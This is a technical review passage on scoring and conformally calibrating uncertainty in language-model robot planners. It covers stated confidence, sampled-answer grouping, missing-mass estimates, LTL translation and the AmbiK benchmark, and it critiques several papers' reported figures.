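*Evaluating Uncertainty-based Failure Detection for Closed-Loop LLM Planners* (Zheng, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested a model that judged from a camera image, after each movement of a robot arm, whether the step had succeeded. The robot asked a person when the model's uncertainty passed a threshold. On 142 examples from five tasks, token probability and entropy tracked the model's accuracy better than its stated confidence did. The threshold was set by hand rather than by conformal calibration, and the model judged finished movements rather than proposed actions.

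### Reasoning models and training

Models' stated confidence still clusters near the top of the scale after long reasoning. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten answers to each of a large set of mathematics questions from three small open models. Fewer than 5% of the answers had a stated confidence below 0.5, and even wrong answers mostly had high confidence.

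Reinforcement learning only partly corrected this. Wang, Luo and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-8B for confidence that matched its correctness. The calibration error fell, but the AUROC did not improve. From an easier mathematics test to a harder one, accuracy dropped by 39.1% but average confidence dropped by only 9.7%.

This happens because, in this kind of training, the model learns only from the confidence values it produces, and the size of each value's update is at most proportional to how often the model produces that value. If a model writes "95%" in 99 of 100 answers, "40%" gets almost no training signal, even when it would be correct.

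Their remedy, CalibSFT, comes before the reinforcement learning. The developer samples 50 answers to each question and gives each answer a target confidence. The target is the average of the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own score, which is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model is right in 30 of 50 attempts, the right answers get a target of 0.80 and the wrong ones 0.30. The model then trains on equal numbers of examples for each target value, so it learns to use the whole scale. Across 16 benchmarks, this step improved calibration error and AUROC for all five reinforcement-learning methods tested, and accuracy stayed about the same.

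*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports a similar change after calibration training. The model gave low confidence for most of its remaining errors, and its rate of confident errors fell to less than a tenth of the earlier level.

These methods need access to the weights and questions with checkable answers. Such questions are plentiful in mathematics, but a household robot would need many scenes labeled with what the user wanted. A percentage written after reasoning also has the same weakness as a letter probability read at that point, because it reflects only the one text that came before it.

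### Stated confidence in robot planners

Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with two planners that rely on the model's own statements. In Prompt Set, the model writes the shortlist itself, for example "Prediction set: [A, C]". In Binary, the robot asks for help whenever the model labels its own action "Uncertain". Neither uses the error rate ε, so a user who wants 95% success instead of 85% has no setting to adjust.

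In the simulated block-and-bowl tests, Prompt Set did worst. Binary did well at some success levels, but it gives the person no shortlist to choose from.

A developer could turn Prompt Set into a score by running it 20 times and recording the fraction of runs in which each option appears in the set. These fractions need not add up to one, so both bowls could score 0.9 in an ambiguous scene, which is impossible when each run names a single action. The KnowNo experiments do not include this variant, and it would take as much computation as any other sampling method.

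*Towards Reliable LLM-based Robot Planning via Combined Uncertainty Estimation* (Yin, Bai and colleagues, 2025) has the most direct comparison of stated confidence with letter probabilities in planners. It tests open Llama models on KnowNo's kitchen and block-and-bowl tasks. The figures below summarize how the success rate changes as the robot asks for help more often, and higher figures are better.

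| Score | Kitchen | Blocks and bowls |
|---|---|---|
| Top letter probability, as in KnowNo | 0.395 | 0.351 |
| Stated percentage | 0.236 | 0.293 |
| Stated percentage after step-by-step reasoning | 0.273 | 0.320 |
| Percentage for each reasoning step | 0.297 | 0.192 |
| Several plans with a percentage each | 0.286 | 0.146 |
| Percentage from a separate chat | 0.120 | 0.301 |
| Probability of "yes" from a separate chat | 0.094 | not tested |
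| CURE, a trained network | 0.534 | 0.732 |

Letter probabilities did better than every kind of stated confidence in both tests. The gap was small for the blocks and bowls, where the plain percentage even had a slightly higher rank correlation with success (0.328 against 0.302). Asking for several plans, which had helped on exam questions, did badly there. Yin and colleagues' method, CURE, did far better than all of these, but it uses the internal activations of an open model and needs training data from similar tasks.

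One text-only question did better than the percentages. Yin and colleagues asked the model whether the instruction gave enough information to identify the object and place the user had in mind. In the kitchen, this yes/no answer had a rank correlation of 0.433 with success, compared with 0.336 for the letter probability. Combining the two raised the figure in the table from 0.395 to 0.501. The question may help because it concerns the instruction, not the action. A model can be sure that microwaving the plastic bowl is sensible without any evidence that the user meant that bowl.

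The model's stated confidence describes the whole scene, so it cannot rank the candidates, but a conformal planner could use it to sort scenes into two groups and calculate a cut-off for each. Kumar and colleagues did the same with easy and hard image tasks, which narrowed the ranges for the easy ones and improved coverage for the hard ones. In a planner, each group would reach the target coverage separately, but would have a smaller calibration set, for instance 200 scenes instead of 400.

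None of these planner experiments applied conformal calibration to the model's stated confidence, and no published experiment appears to have done so. Yin and colleagues list the missing calibration among their limitations. The closest work outside robotics is *From Debate to Decision* (2026), which lets several models debate a question, pools their probabilities for each answer, and uses one minus the pooled probability as the score for standard conformal calibration. Coverage would also hold for a planner's stated percentages, but nobody has measured how many questions the robot would ask.

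A developer can test whether stated confidence works as a score with one query per scene, asking the model for a percentage for every option. They can first check how often the right action gets 0% in the labelled scenes, because the cut-off would fall to zero if that share exceeded ε.

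## How are free-form actions scored when there is no list of options?

Most of the planners described so far choose from a list of options, but a planner can also let the model write the next action freely, as a sentence, robot code or a logical formula. There is then no option letter whose probability could serve as the score, and the probability of the whole answer depends too much on its length and wording. Researchers therefore sample many answers, group those that mean the same thing and score the groups.

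### From sampled answers to scored groups

For an action written as a sentence, the procedure is as follows.

1. Run the same prompt m times. The m answers form the candidate pool.
2. Discard answers that the robot cannot use, such as those that name a skill it lacks.
3. Merge answers that mean the same into groups.
4. Score each group by its share of the remaining answers.
5. In each calibration scene, find the group that matches what the user wanted, record its score, and set the cut-off from these scores as usual.
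6. In a new scene, repeat steps 1 to 4 and keep every group that passes the cut-off.

*ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five answers to the instruction to pick up the red box and place it in storage. Two answers name the red box, one names a red package, one names a green bottle, and one breaks the required format. The planner discards the malformed answer, so the red box scores 2/4 = 0.50 and the other two objects score 0.25 each. The planner then compares the answers' embeddings. The red box and the red package have a similarity of 0.80, above the merging threshold of 0.75, so they become one group with a score of 0.50 + 0.25 = 0.75.

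ConformalNL2LTL discards answers that break the required format and scores each action by its share of the valid ones. If nine of ten answers are invalid, the remaining one scores 1.0, and the robot may act on it without asking for help. Dividing by all ten would give it 0.1. Coverage holds with either rule, but dividing by all ten makes the robot more likely to stop when most of the model's answers are invalid.

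### How a merging error changes the questions

Suppose the model responds to "Place the bowl in the microwave" 20 times, in a kitchen with a plastic bowl and a metal one.

| Answer | Times |
|---|---|
| put the plastic bowl in the microwave | 6 |
| open the microwave and put the plastic bowl inside | 5 |
| put the metal bowl in the microwave | 5 |
| open the microwave and put the metal bowl inside | 2 |
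| wash the plastic bowl | 2 |

With a cut-off of 0.30, the robot's behaviour depends on how the planner groups these answers.

| Grouping | Scores | What passes | Robot's behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | plastic 0.55, metal 0.35, washing 0.10 | both bowls | asks which bowl |
| Paraphrases kept apart | 0.30, 0.25, 0.25, 0.10, 0.10 | one wording for the plastic bowl | uses the plastic bowl without asking |
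| Both bowls merged | microwaving 0.90, washing 0.10 | the merged group | uses the plastic bowl, the commonest wording, without asking |

If the planner also treats paraphrases as separate actions in the calibration scenes, the right actions get lower scores there and the cut-off falls, perhaps to 0.20. Three of the five wordings then pass, and the robot asks a question that mentions the plastic bowl twice. Calibration can't fix the opposite error, grouping different actions together, because no cut-off can separate two actions in the same group.

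Comparing words is a poor way to merge robot actions. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two sentences share in the same order, allowing gaps, relative to their lengths. The sentences "put the plastic bowl in the microwave" and "put the metal bowl in the microwave" share six of seven words and score 0.86. The two paraphrases for microwaving the plastic bowl score only 0.50, so any threshold low enough to merge them would also merge the actions for the two different bowls.

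ConformalNL2LTL reduces this risk by checking object numbers before it compares wording, so "box 1" and "package 2" never merge. A kitchen planner could similarly match each object in an answer to the robot's list of detected objects, and merge two answers only if they use the same skill, object and destination.

### Which groups count as right?

Calibration also needs a rule for deciding which answers are acceptable. *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) calls this rule an admission function. For trivia questions, it accepts only an exact match with a reference answer, ignoring articles, capitals and punctuation. For news summaries, it accepts a ROUGE-L score of at least 0.35 against a human summary. The coverage guarantee applies to whatever the rule accepts. In a kitchen planner, a rule that accepted any answer with an overlap of 0.80 would count the metal bowl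 as right when the user wanted the plastic one.

A person can label the groups instead, but some instructions can be read in two ways. Sundarsingh and colleagues discuss one that tells a robot to avoid region 5 until it reaches street 4 "while" making a delivery. The delivery may be a separate task, or it may have to follow the arrival at street 4. They treated it as separate and counted the other reading as wrong. If the person who labels the calibration scenes reads such instructions differently from the eventual user, the guarantee may not hold for that user.

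The developer should also label each group by its most common wording, because that is the action the robot would carry out. Suppose a merged group contains wordings for both bowls, and the developer marks it as right because the user's bowl is among them. Coverage then holds for the group, but the robot may still act on the other bowl if the most common wording names it.

In tasks with several steps and several acceptable actions, the guarantee also depends on which action the user chooses. Calibration follows the highest-scoring acceptable action at each step, so choosing a different one leads to situations that the calibration scenes do not represent. Ren and colleagues therefore list the options by score and ask the user to choose the highest-scoring acceptable one.

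### Semantic entropy

A planner can also summarize the groups in a single number. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar proposed semantic entropy in 2023, and Ren and colleagues cite it as part of the inspiration for KnowNo's multiple-choice format. It is the entropy of the groups' shares:

H = −Σ P(C) log P(C)

P(C) is the share of answers in group C, and the sum runs over all groups. In the bowl example, the entropy is 0.93 with correct groups, 1.51 if the planner puts paraphrases in separate groups, and 0.33 if it puts answers about the two bowls in the same group. Like the entropy of letter counts, this entropy can help the planner decide whether to ask but cannot be used to produce a shortlist.

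Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi (2026) add conformal calibration in *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy*. Their method, ACSE, samples ten answers, groups their embeddings and gives every answer a partial membership in every group. It divides the entropy of the average memberships by its maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, then raises the score if the groups look unreliable, for instance because the largest group is small or its members differ a lot.

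In their example, the system is asked for the capital of Australia, and nine of ten answers are Sydney. The entropy score is 0.55, just below the cut-off of 0.58, so the system would give the wrong answer. The adjustment raises the score to 0.62, so the system declines to answer.

The illustration does not quite match the formula. An answer's membership in a group is proportional to (1 + cosine similarity)/2, so an answer gets substantial weight even in unrelated groups. With a nine-to-one split and a similarity of 0.5 between the Sydney and Canberra groups, the weights would be 0.56 and 0.44 and the entropy score 0.99. The reported weights of 0.87 and 0.13 require a similarity of about −0.9, so the two groups would have to point in nearly opposite directions.

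ACSE can also fail to distinguish nearly identical instructions. It merges groups whose average similarity is above 0.65, and sentences that differ only in "plastic" and "metal" will often be more similar than that. If all the answers end up in one group, the score is 0, which the adjustment leaves unchanged, so the robot would never ask about the bowls.

On trivia questions with Mistral-7B, a small open model, ACSE separated right from wrong answers better than the other methods, with an AUROC of 0.88 compared with 0.80 for the best alternative and 0.73 for ordinary semantic entropy. When Karimi and colleagues set the target error rate to 10%, the system answered 75.8% of questions, and 8.8% of those answers were wrong.

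Their theorem guarantees that, if the model's answer is right, the system accepts it with probability at least 1−ε. It does not bound the error rate among accepted answers, although the paper's summary says it does. Suppose the model is right in 50 of 100 scenes and ε is 0.1. The theorem guarantees that the robot will act in about 45 of those 50 scenes, but it sets no limit on how often the robot acts in the other 50. If the robot also acted in all of those, more than half of its actions would be wrong. The theorem for ACSE's sets of answers has the same condition and applies only to right answers that the model has already written.

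### When the model never writes the right action

A pool of sampled answers may not contain the right action. In LofreeCP, Su and colleagues give a calibration scene an infinite nonconformity score when this happens. With 99 calibration scenes and ε = 0.1, q̂ is the 90th smallest score. If the right action is missing from the pool in 12 scenes, only 87 scores are finite, so the 90th is infinite. The prediction set must then contain every possible action, including those the model never wrote, and the robot can't list them all.

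If the correct answer is not among the samples, ConformalNL2LTL gives it a frequency of 0, so its nonconformity score is 1. Sundarsingh and colleagues note that if the cut-off also reaches 1, the prediction set should contain every output the model could write. But their algorithm adds only sampled answers, so the guarantee fails in that case.

The share of scenes with a missing right action therefore limits how low an error rate a developer can choose. Wang and colleagues, in *Beyond Surface Statistics*, calculate the lowest usable ε as the number of such scenes divided by N+1, which is 12/100 in this example. The numerator should be one larger, because at ε = 0.12 the recipe needs the 88th score, which is infinite. The lowest usable ε is therefore 0.13.

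Dropping the 12 scenes would produce a finite cut-off, but Wang and colleagues warn against it because the remaining 87 would no longer represent all scenes. The cut-off would give 90% coverage only in scenes where the model writes the right action. These are about 88% of scenes, so overall coverage would be about 79%. Drawing more samples is a better remedy, though it doesn't help if the model never writes the action the user wants.

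### The unlisted option

KnowNo avoids infinite scores with its fifth option, "an option not listed here". If none of the four generated actions is right in a calibration scene, the fifth option counts as the right one, and the calibration uses the probability of its letter. In a new scene, if the prediction set includes this option and it is the right one, the person tells the robot what to do. The plan then counts as a success, so coverage holds even though the model never generated the right action.

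When the right action isn't listed, the user has to do more work and describe it instead of choosing from the list. In the drawer scene, where the model listed the top drawer and a non-existent bottom drawer, the user would have to say "the middle drawer". The robot must also be able to carry out whatever the user describes. If the set contains only the unlisted option, the robot must ask even though there is just one entry, because it has no action to carry out.

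Low scores for the fifth option can also make the robot ask for help more often in other scenes. Suppose the fifth option is right in 12 of 99 calibration scenes, and the model's three highest scores for it in those scenes are 0.30, 0.12 and 0.06. If the right action scores above 0.06 in the other 87 scenes, the cut-off at ε = 0.1 is 0.06. In the scene with the rotten apple and the dirty sponge, four of the five options would pass that cut-off, so the robot would ask about them even though one option had a score of 0.56.

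The number of questions therefore depends on whether the fifth option scores higher when the model's list is incomplete. Developers can check this by comparing that option's scores in calibration scenes where it is right and where it is wrong.

### Calibrating when to stop sampling

Conformal Language Modeling, by Quach and colleagues, calibrates the sampling procedure itself. The procedure builds a set by adding answers one at a time, using three thresholds.

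1. Draw an answer from the model.
2. Reject it if its estimated quality is below a threshold.
3. Reject it if it is too similar to an answer already in the set.
4. Otherwise, add it to the set.
5. Stop when the confidence in the whole set reaches a threshold, or after 20 draws.

In the experiments, an answer's quality was its probability corrected for length, and a set's confidence was either the highest quality in the set or the sum of the qualities. These scores require token probabilities, so a planner with text-only access can instead use the simplest variant, which skips the rejection steps and uses the number of draws as the set's confidence.

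Suppose each draw has a 30% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that seven draws are all wrong is 0.7⁷, or about 8%, so stopping after seven draws keeps the error rate below ε = 0.1. In practice, the chance that a draw is right is unknown and differs between scenes, so the thresholds need calibration.

The developer tries many combinations of the three thresholds on the calibration scenes and counts how often each produces a set without an acceptable answer. A statistical test then checks whether each combination's true failure rate is below ε. With 400 scenes and ε = 0.1, a combination that fails in 28 scenes has a p-value of about 0.02, because a true failure rate of 10% would rarely produce so few failures. One that fails in 36 scenes has a p-value of about 0.28 and doesn't qualify, even though its observed failure rate is only 9%. The procedure corrects for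 testing many combinations, then picks a qualifying one with small sets and few wasted draws.

The method guarantees that, for at least 95% of possible calibration sets, the chosen thresholds produce a set containing an acceptable answer in at least 1−ε of new scenes. The other answers in the set may be wrong. If no combination of thresholds qualifies, the method returns nothing for the whole task. This happens, for example, when the first 20 draws too often contain no acceptable answer.

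Calibrating the similarity threshold protects against some merging errors. If a setting rejects the metal bowl as a duplicate of the plastic one, that setting fails in every calibration scene where the user wanted the metal bowl. If a developer fixes the threshold in advance, calibration does not reveal that the setting is bad, and the errors only lower the cut-off.

On trivia questions, sets scored by their answers' probabilities were, on average, less than half the size of sets scored by counting draws. The advantage was smaller for tasks with long outputs, such as summaries and X-ray reports.

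### Estimating how much the model has not yet written

*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen*, by Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, presents CPQ, a method that works with text-only access. CPQ adds an "everything else" label for all answers not in the pool. This label plays the same role as KnowNo's unlisted option, but its score comes from the pattern of sampled answers rather than from an option letter.

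The score uses the missing mass, which is the total probability of the answers the model has not yet written. The Good–Turing method estimates this by dividing the number of answers seen exactly once by the number of samples. Suppose 20 samples contain one answer twelve times, another five times and three others once each. The estimate is 3/20, so the next sample has about a 15% chance of being a new answer.

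This number describes the model's own answers and may be very different from the chance that the right action is unseen. If all 20 samples are "top drawer", the estimate is 0, though the user may want the middle drawer. If the samples include the right action and three strange answers, the estimate is 0.15, although nothing useful is missing. CPQ's optimality proofs assume that the model's answers follow the same distribution as the right ones, but its coverage guarantee does not.

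Each answer in the pool gets a nonconformity score between 0 and 1, equal to 1 minus its estimated probability. The label "everything else" gets a score between 1 and 2, equal to 2 minus the missing mass. The label can therefore enter a prediction set only after every answer in the pool has entered.

In the example with 99 calibration scenes and ε = 0.1, the right action is missing from the samples in 12 scenes, and q̂ is the third-lowest of the 12 scores for "everything else". If the three highest missing masses in those scenes are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.15, q̂ is 1.85. Every sampled answer then passes in every new scene, and "everything else" also passes wherever the missing mass is at least 0.15. With 20 samples per scene, the robot acts without asking for help only when all of them agree. If the missing mass is 0 in ten or more of the 12 scenes, q̂ is 2 and the robot always asks.

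Merging errors also affect the estimate of the missing mass. If the same action appears in two samples with different wording and the planner fails to merge them, they count as two answers seen once each. With 20 samples, this adds 0.10 to the estimate.

CPQ also decides how many samples to draw in each scene. It estimates how much one more sample would reduce the missing mass as 2 × N₂/t², where N₂ is the number of answers seen exactly twice and t is the number of samples. With two such answers after 20 samples, the estimated reduction is 0.01. Sampling should stop when the estimate falls below a threshold, which the developer sets on separate scenes to meet an average budget. The printed algorithm reverses this comparison, so a developer should follow the text instead. The estimate is also zero until some answer has appeared twice, so a planner needs a minimum number of samples before applying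 the rule.

Noorani and colleagues compared CPQ with Conformal Language Modeling and a later variant, SCOPE-Gen, using the same average number of samples for each method. They added an "everything else" label to the other two methods so that all three could reach the same coverage. The table shows how often the prediction sets contained that label.

| Task | Target coverage | Conformal Language Modeling | SCOPE-Gen | CPQ |
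|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming shapes from drawing commands | 60% | 40% | 38% | 7% |
| School mathematics | 95% | 70% | 61% | 16% |
| Working out dates | 70% | 32% | 51% | 25% |

When fewer sets contain "everything else", a person has to describe an action to the robot less often. The robot may not ask fewer questions, though, because CPQ avoids the label partly by including more of the sampled answers. The experiments report average set sizes but not how many sets contain exactly one answer.

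### One plan instead of a shortlist

A person may not want to compare several complete plans. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson et al., 2026) describes a method that returns a single answer or abstains. For a robot plan, a second model would rate the chance that each step is right if the earlier steps are right, and the plan's score would be the product of these ratings. A plan with steps rated 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80 would score about 0.68. The system samples several plans, drops those that score below a calibrated threshold and picks one of the rest at random.

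The random draw also includes abstention, with a small weight chosen in advance. If that weight is 0.1, the robot abstains 10% of the time when every plan passes, 18% of the time when half pass, and every time when none pass. The weight therefore sets a minimum rate at which the robot asks for help, even in the easiest scenes.

The guarantee limits the average loss over all scenes. If a wrong plan counts as 1 and a right plan or an abstention as 0, the share of scenes with a wrong plan is at most ε. Emmenegger and colleagues prove this limit for a draw from the sampled plans. They also show that, as the calibration data grow, the risk of drawing from the model's full distribution approaches the same value. They tested the method on biographies and mathematics problems, not on robots.

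### Instructions translated into formulas

ConformalNL2LTL applies group frequencies to robot instructions. It translates them into linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "eventually", "always" and "until". "Pick up the red box and place it in storage" becomes

eventually (holding red box and eventually (in storage and put down))

Conventional planning software can then compute a route and a sequence of actions that satisfy the formula.

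Small changes to a formula can greatly alter its meaning. For "Go to monument 3, take a picture and stay there", the model closed a bracket too early, so its formula required the robot to be at the monument from the start. Most of the errors were misplaced brackets.

The system writes the formula one symbol at a time. At each step it asks GPT-4o ten times for the next operator, bracket or action, merges actions that mean the same thing, and builds a prediction set. If the set has more than one entry, a second model, DeepSeek-V3, answers the same question ten times, and the system keeps only the answers in both models' sets. It asks the user only if more than one answer remains. Calibration works as in KnowNo's multi-step tasks, using the lowest frequency of any correct symbol in either model's answers.

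Sundarsingh and colleagues tested the system on a set of 1,000 instructions for delivery and transport robots. They repeated the test ten times, each time with 200 instructions for calibration and 20 for testing. The help figures are the share of formulas for which the user had to choose an answer at least once.

| Target | Success, two models | Help, two models | Success, GPT-4o alone | Help, GPT-4o alone |
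|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.4% | 0% | 95.3% | 30% |
| 97% | 96.8% | 2.5% | 97.0% | 36% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 4% | 98.2% | 36.5% |

Adding a second model removed most of the questions. This works because the instruction usually contains everything needed to translate it, so another model can resolve the uncertainty. But two models can't determine which bowl a user has in mind, and if both tend to choose the plastic one, the set of answers they share may leave out the right one.

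With GPT-4o alone and a target of 95%, using five answers per step instead of ten raised the share of formulas that needed help from 30% to 58%. The formula for the red box has 12 symbols, counting brackets and an end marker, so ten answers per symbol take 120 calls. At the earlier estimate of 3.5 cents per call, that would cost $4.20 with GPT-6 Astra.

The finished formula is guaranteed to have the intended meaning for at least 1−ε of instructions from the same source as the calibration set. This guarantee requires the number of samples and the merging threshold to stay the same, and the user to pick the right answer whenever it is on the list. It does not cover whether the robot can carry out the formula. Sundarsingh and colleagues state that the help rate is as low as possible if the scores are true probabilities, but the theorem they cite, by Sadinle and colleagues, covers only the average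 set size.

On instructions from other areas, such as sending messages or greeting people, success fell to 79.5% for a target of 95% and 84.5% for a target of 99%. The prediction sets often left out the right answer, and the system rarely asked a question that could have recovered it. The user had to help with only 3.5% and 6% of the formulas, respectively.

### Planners that write code

A planner's next step can also be code that the robot's software runs. The sampling procedure is the same, but merging by text works even less well, because two programs with entirely different variable names can move the same bowl, and changing one word can make a program move a different bowl.

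A planner could instead run each sampled program in a simulation of the current scene, discard those that crash, and group those that leave the objects in the same places. This grouping separates the two bowls without a similarity threshold, but it can merge programs that reach the same result by different routes, one of which might carry a knife past the user. To tell such programs apart, the planner would have to compare the routes as well as the results.

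Software can check exactly whether two formulas in linear temporal logic are equivalent, so a planner that samples complete formulas could merge equivalent ones without error. Programs have no such general test, so the accuracy of their groups depends on the simulation. If the simulated kitchen lacks an object that the real one has, two programs may behave the same in simulation but differently in the real kitchen. Coverage still holds for the choice of group, as long as the calibration scenes went through the same simulation, but the robot may carry out the wrong program from the right group.

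## How much does the choice of score change set size and help rate?

Conformal calibration works with any of these scores, so a developer chooses between them by how many questions the planner asks with each one and how much computation each one needs. The comparison must be designed carefully, because a bad design can show a large difference between two equally good scores.

### What a fair comparison keeps constant

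Both scores should come from the same model and rate the same candidate actions in the same scenes. If each planner writes its own list of actions, a lower help rate may come from a better list rather than a better score. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) similarly requires that, when stated confidence is compared with token probabilities, both numbers and the correctness label refer to the same answer to the same question.

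The two planners should also achieve the same coverage, not just have the same target. Tied scores push coverage above the target, and higher coverage means larger sets and more questions. In CoFineLLM's grid world, the help rate after cross-entropy training nearly doubled when the target rose from 85% to 90%. A few points of coverage can therefore matter as much as a change of score.

Researchers can equalize coverage by trying many cut-offs for each score and comparing help rates at equal success, as Mullen and Manocha did with LAP and KnowNo. They should report the whole range of success rates, because a comparison at a single rate can exaggerate one method's advantage. In the simulated test, LAP's help rate at 60% success was less than a third of KnowNo's. The areas under the curve of success against help, which summarize all the cut-offs, were much closer, at 0.780 for LAP and 0.699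 for KnowNo. In the kitchen test, they were 0.72 and 0.67.

The average set size should come with a count of sets that hold no action, one action, two actions and so on. Empty sets need their own column because a robot with an empty set has to stop, but a help rate based only on sets with several actions includes that scene among those where the robot needed no help.

The help rate also depends on the unit it is calculated over. Sundarsingh and colleagues report that ConformalNL2LTL had a user intervention rate of 0.378% and that 4% of formulas needed a user's help. The smaller figure is probably per symbol, since a formula can have a dozen symbols.

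### How much coverage varies between calibration sets

An experiment often uses only one calibration set, and its coverage may differ from the target. With 100 calibration scenes and a target of 80%, long-run coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters 81 and 20, which has a standard deviation of 3.9 percentage points. The table gives the spread for several calibration set sizes at the same target.

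| Calibration scenes | Standard deviation of coverage | Range for 95% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.5 points | 69% to 90% |
| 100 | 3.9 points | 72% to 87% |
| 200 | 2.8 points | 74% to 85% |
| 400 | 2.0 points | 76% to 84% |

A finite test set also adds noise, about 1.4 points with 800 test scenes. Two planners with 100 calibration scenes each can therefore differ by several points in coverage, and by more in help rate, even if their scores are equally good.

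Researchers can reduce this noise by randomly splitting the labelled scenes into calibration and test sets many times and averaging the results. This takes no extra calls, because the planner computes each scene's scores only once. Yang and Liu used 100 random splits for each of eight exam subjects. *Unifying Conformal Language Tasks with In-Context Ensembles* (2026) reports average coverage within one point of the target on all seven of its datasets, with only 100 labelled samples. An average can be this close even though coverage with individual calibration sets differs from the target by four points.

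Testing both scores on the same scenes also makes a difference in help rate easier to detect. Suppose two planners each ask for help in about half of the scenes, and in 15% of scenes only one of them asks. With 400 shared test scenes, the standard error of the difference in their help rates is about 2 percentage points. If each planner had its own 400 scenes, it would be about 3.5 points, and a real difference of five points would be hard to tell from chance.

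### The AmbiK benchmark

AmbiK is the main published attempt to compare scores from different families on robot instructions. Ivanova and colleagues wrote 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks with the help of language models and had people check them. In one pair, the kitchen has both a glass and a plastic container. The clear task is "Fill the glass food storage container with honey", and the ambiguous one leaves out the word "glass".

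In 42% of the pairs, the ambiguity is a matter of preference, as with the container, and a good planner should always ask. Common sense resolves the ambiguity in 42.5% and knowledge of safety resolves it in 15.5%, so a good planner should rarely ask in those cases. The scenes are much harder than KnowNo's, with an average of 22.8 objects compared with three or four, and the plans average 7.4 steps.

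Ivanova and colleagues used 100 examples for calibration, half of them ambiguous, and 800 for testing, with a target of 80%. They ran three conformal methods: KnowNo, LAP and LofreeCP, which scores actions by how often they recur in repeated runs. They also ran two uncalibrated methods. Binary asks for help if the model labels its own action "Uncertain", and No Help always acts. The four main models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Llama 2 (7B) and Llama 3 (8B), all now outdated.

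The table gives help rates for each kind of task. The last column is the share of pairs in which the ambiguous task got a larger prediction set than its clear counterpart.

| Method | Model | Clear | Preference | Common sense | Safety | Larger set for ambiguous task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | GPT-3.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 27% |
| KnowNo | GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| KnowNo | Llama 2 | 58% | 56% | 54% | 56% | 29% |
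| KnowNo | Llama 3 | 52% | 50% | 52% | 52% | 40% |
| LAP | GPT-3.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 18% |
| LAP | GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| LAP | Llama 2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LAP | Llama 3 | 8% | 8% | 9% | 8% | 40% |
| LofreeCP | GPT-3.5 | 34% | 24% | 40% | 26% | 28% |
| LofreeCP | GPT-4 | 22% | 18% | 27% | 19% | 20% |
| LofreeCP | Llama 2 | 100% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 3% |
| LofreeCP | Llama 3 | 75% | 77% | 77% | 81% | 44% |

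Binary and No Help had a help rate of zero with every model. No method had a noticeably higher help rate on preference tasks than on clear tasks, and LofreeCP with the GPT models had a lower one.

The last column makes the results look better than they are, because it leaves out the pairs in which the clear task got the larger set. If the two tasks in each pair got sets of one to four actions at random, the ambiguous task would have the larger set in 37.5% of pairs, which is close to KnowNo's 40% with Llama 3.

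### The thresholds do not fit the help rates

Ivanova and colleagues conclude that a model's logits are probably a poor measure of its uncertainty, but the published numbers are not consistent enough to support this. The conclusion would be important for planners that use letter probabilities.

KnowNo's scores add up to one in every scene, so the calibrated threshold q̂ limits how often the robot can ask. If q̂ is 0.26, an action needs a confidence of at least 0.74 to pass, so at most one action can pass. The next table compares the help rate implied by each reported q̂ with the help rate in the results. Its last row comes from an extra test in which Llama 2 wrote the options and Flan-T5, a small Google model, picked the letter.

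| Model that picks the letter | Reported q̂ | Cut-off on confidence | Help rate this implies | Reported help rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.00 | 0.00 | near 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.00 | near 100% | 0% |
| Llama 2 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0% | 54–58% |
| Llama 3 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0% | 50–52% |
| Flan-T5 | 0.57 | 0.43 | low | 0% |

Rounding does not resolve the conflict for the GPT models. If q̂ was rounded to 1.00, the cut-off could be as high as 0.005, and an overconfident model might score every option but one below that. But each set would then hold one action, which would have to be correct about 80% of the time, and the reported success was far lower.

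The numbers would fit if the planner had kept every option whose confidence was at least q̂, instead of the correct 1−q̂. With a threshold of 1.00, only an option with nearly all the probability would pass, so every set would hold at most one action and the robot would never ask. Two or three options could pass with a threshold of 0.26 or 0.17, but at most one could with 0.57.

This rule could also explain how, with GPT-3.5, the ambiguous task got the larger set in 27% of pairs even though the help rate was zero. In those pairs, the ambiguous task would have a set of one and the clear task an empty set, although the measure's definition excludes such pairs. This explanation is inferred from the published figures, and only the code that built the sets could confirm it.

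The thresholds for LAP are odd too. LAP multiplies a probability by a feasibility term between 0 and 1, so its nonconformity score cannot exceed 1, but the reported thresholds run from 1.18 to 3.35. The threshold for both GPT models is 2.72, which is e to two decimals, so the code may have exponentiated a score of 1.

LofreeCP's thresholds make more sense. They range from 0.84 to 1.09, which fits its formula if the code adds 1 to every score, and that wouldn't change the sets. With GPT-4's threshold of 1.09, almost every sampled answer would pass, and the robot would ask for help whenever the runs disagreed. They disagreed in 22% of clear tasks and 18% of preference tasks. On that reading, the variation between GPT-4's answers was unrelated to whether the user had left something unsaid.

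### Matching keywords is different from coverage

AmbiK measures success by the intent coverage rate, the share of expected keywords that appear in the prediction set. For the honey task, the keyword is "glass". A set with several actions contains more text, so it has more chances to match a keyword.

Calibration and testing used different criteria for a correct action. For preference tasks, calibration accepted any object on the shortlist, so both the glass and the plastic container counted as correct. A set that held only the plastic container would succeed in calibration but fail in testing if the user wanted the glass one. If the planner always chose one container and the user wanted each equally often, 80% coverage in calibration would become 40% in testing.

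This mismatch cannot be the whole explanation, because the two tests used the same keywords for clear tasks. On those tasks, KnowNo's intent coverage was 28% with GPT-3.5 and 9% with GPT-4. In the main results, no conformal method exceeded 53% coverage on any kind of task, although the target was 80%. With 100 calibration scenes, a properly calibrated planner's coverage would almost never fall below 70%.

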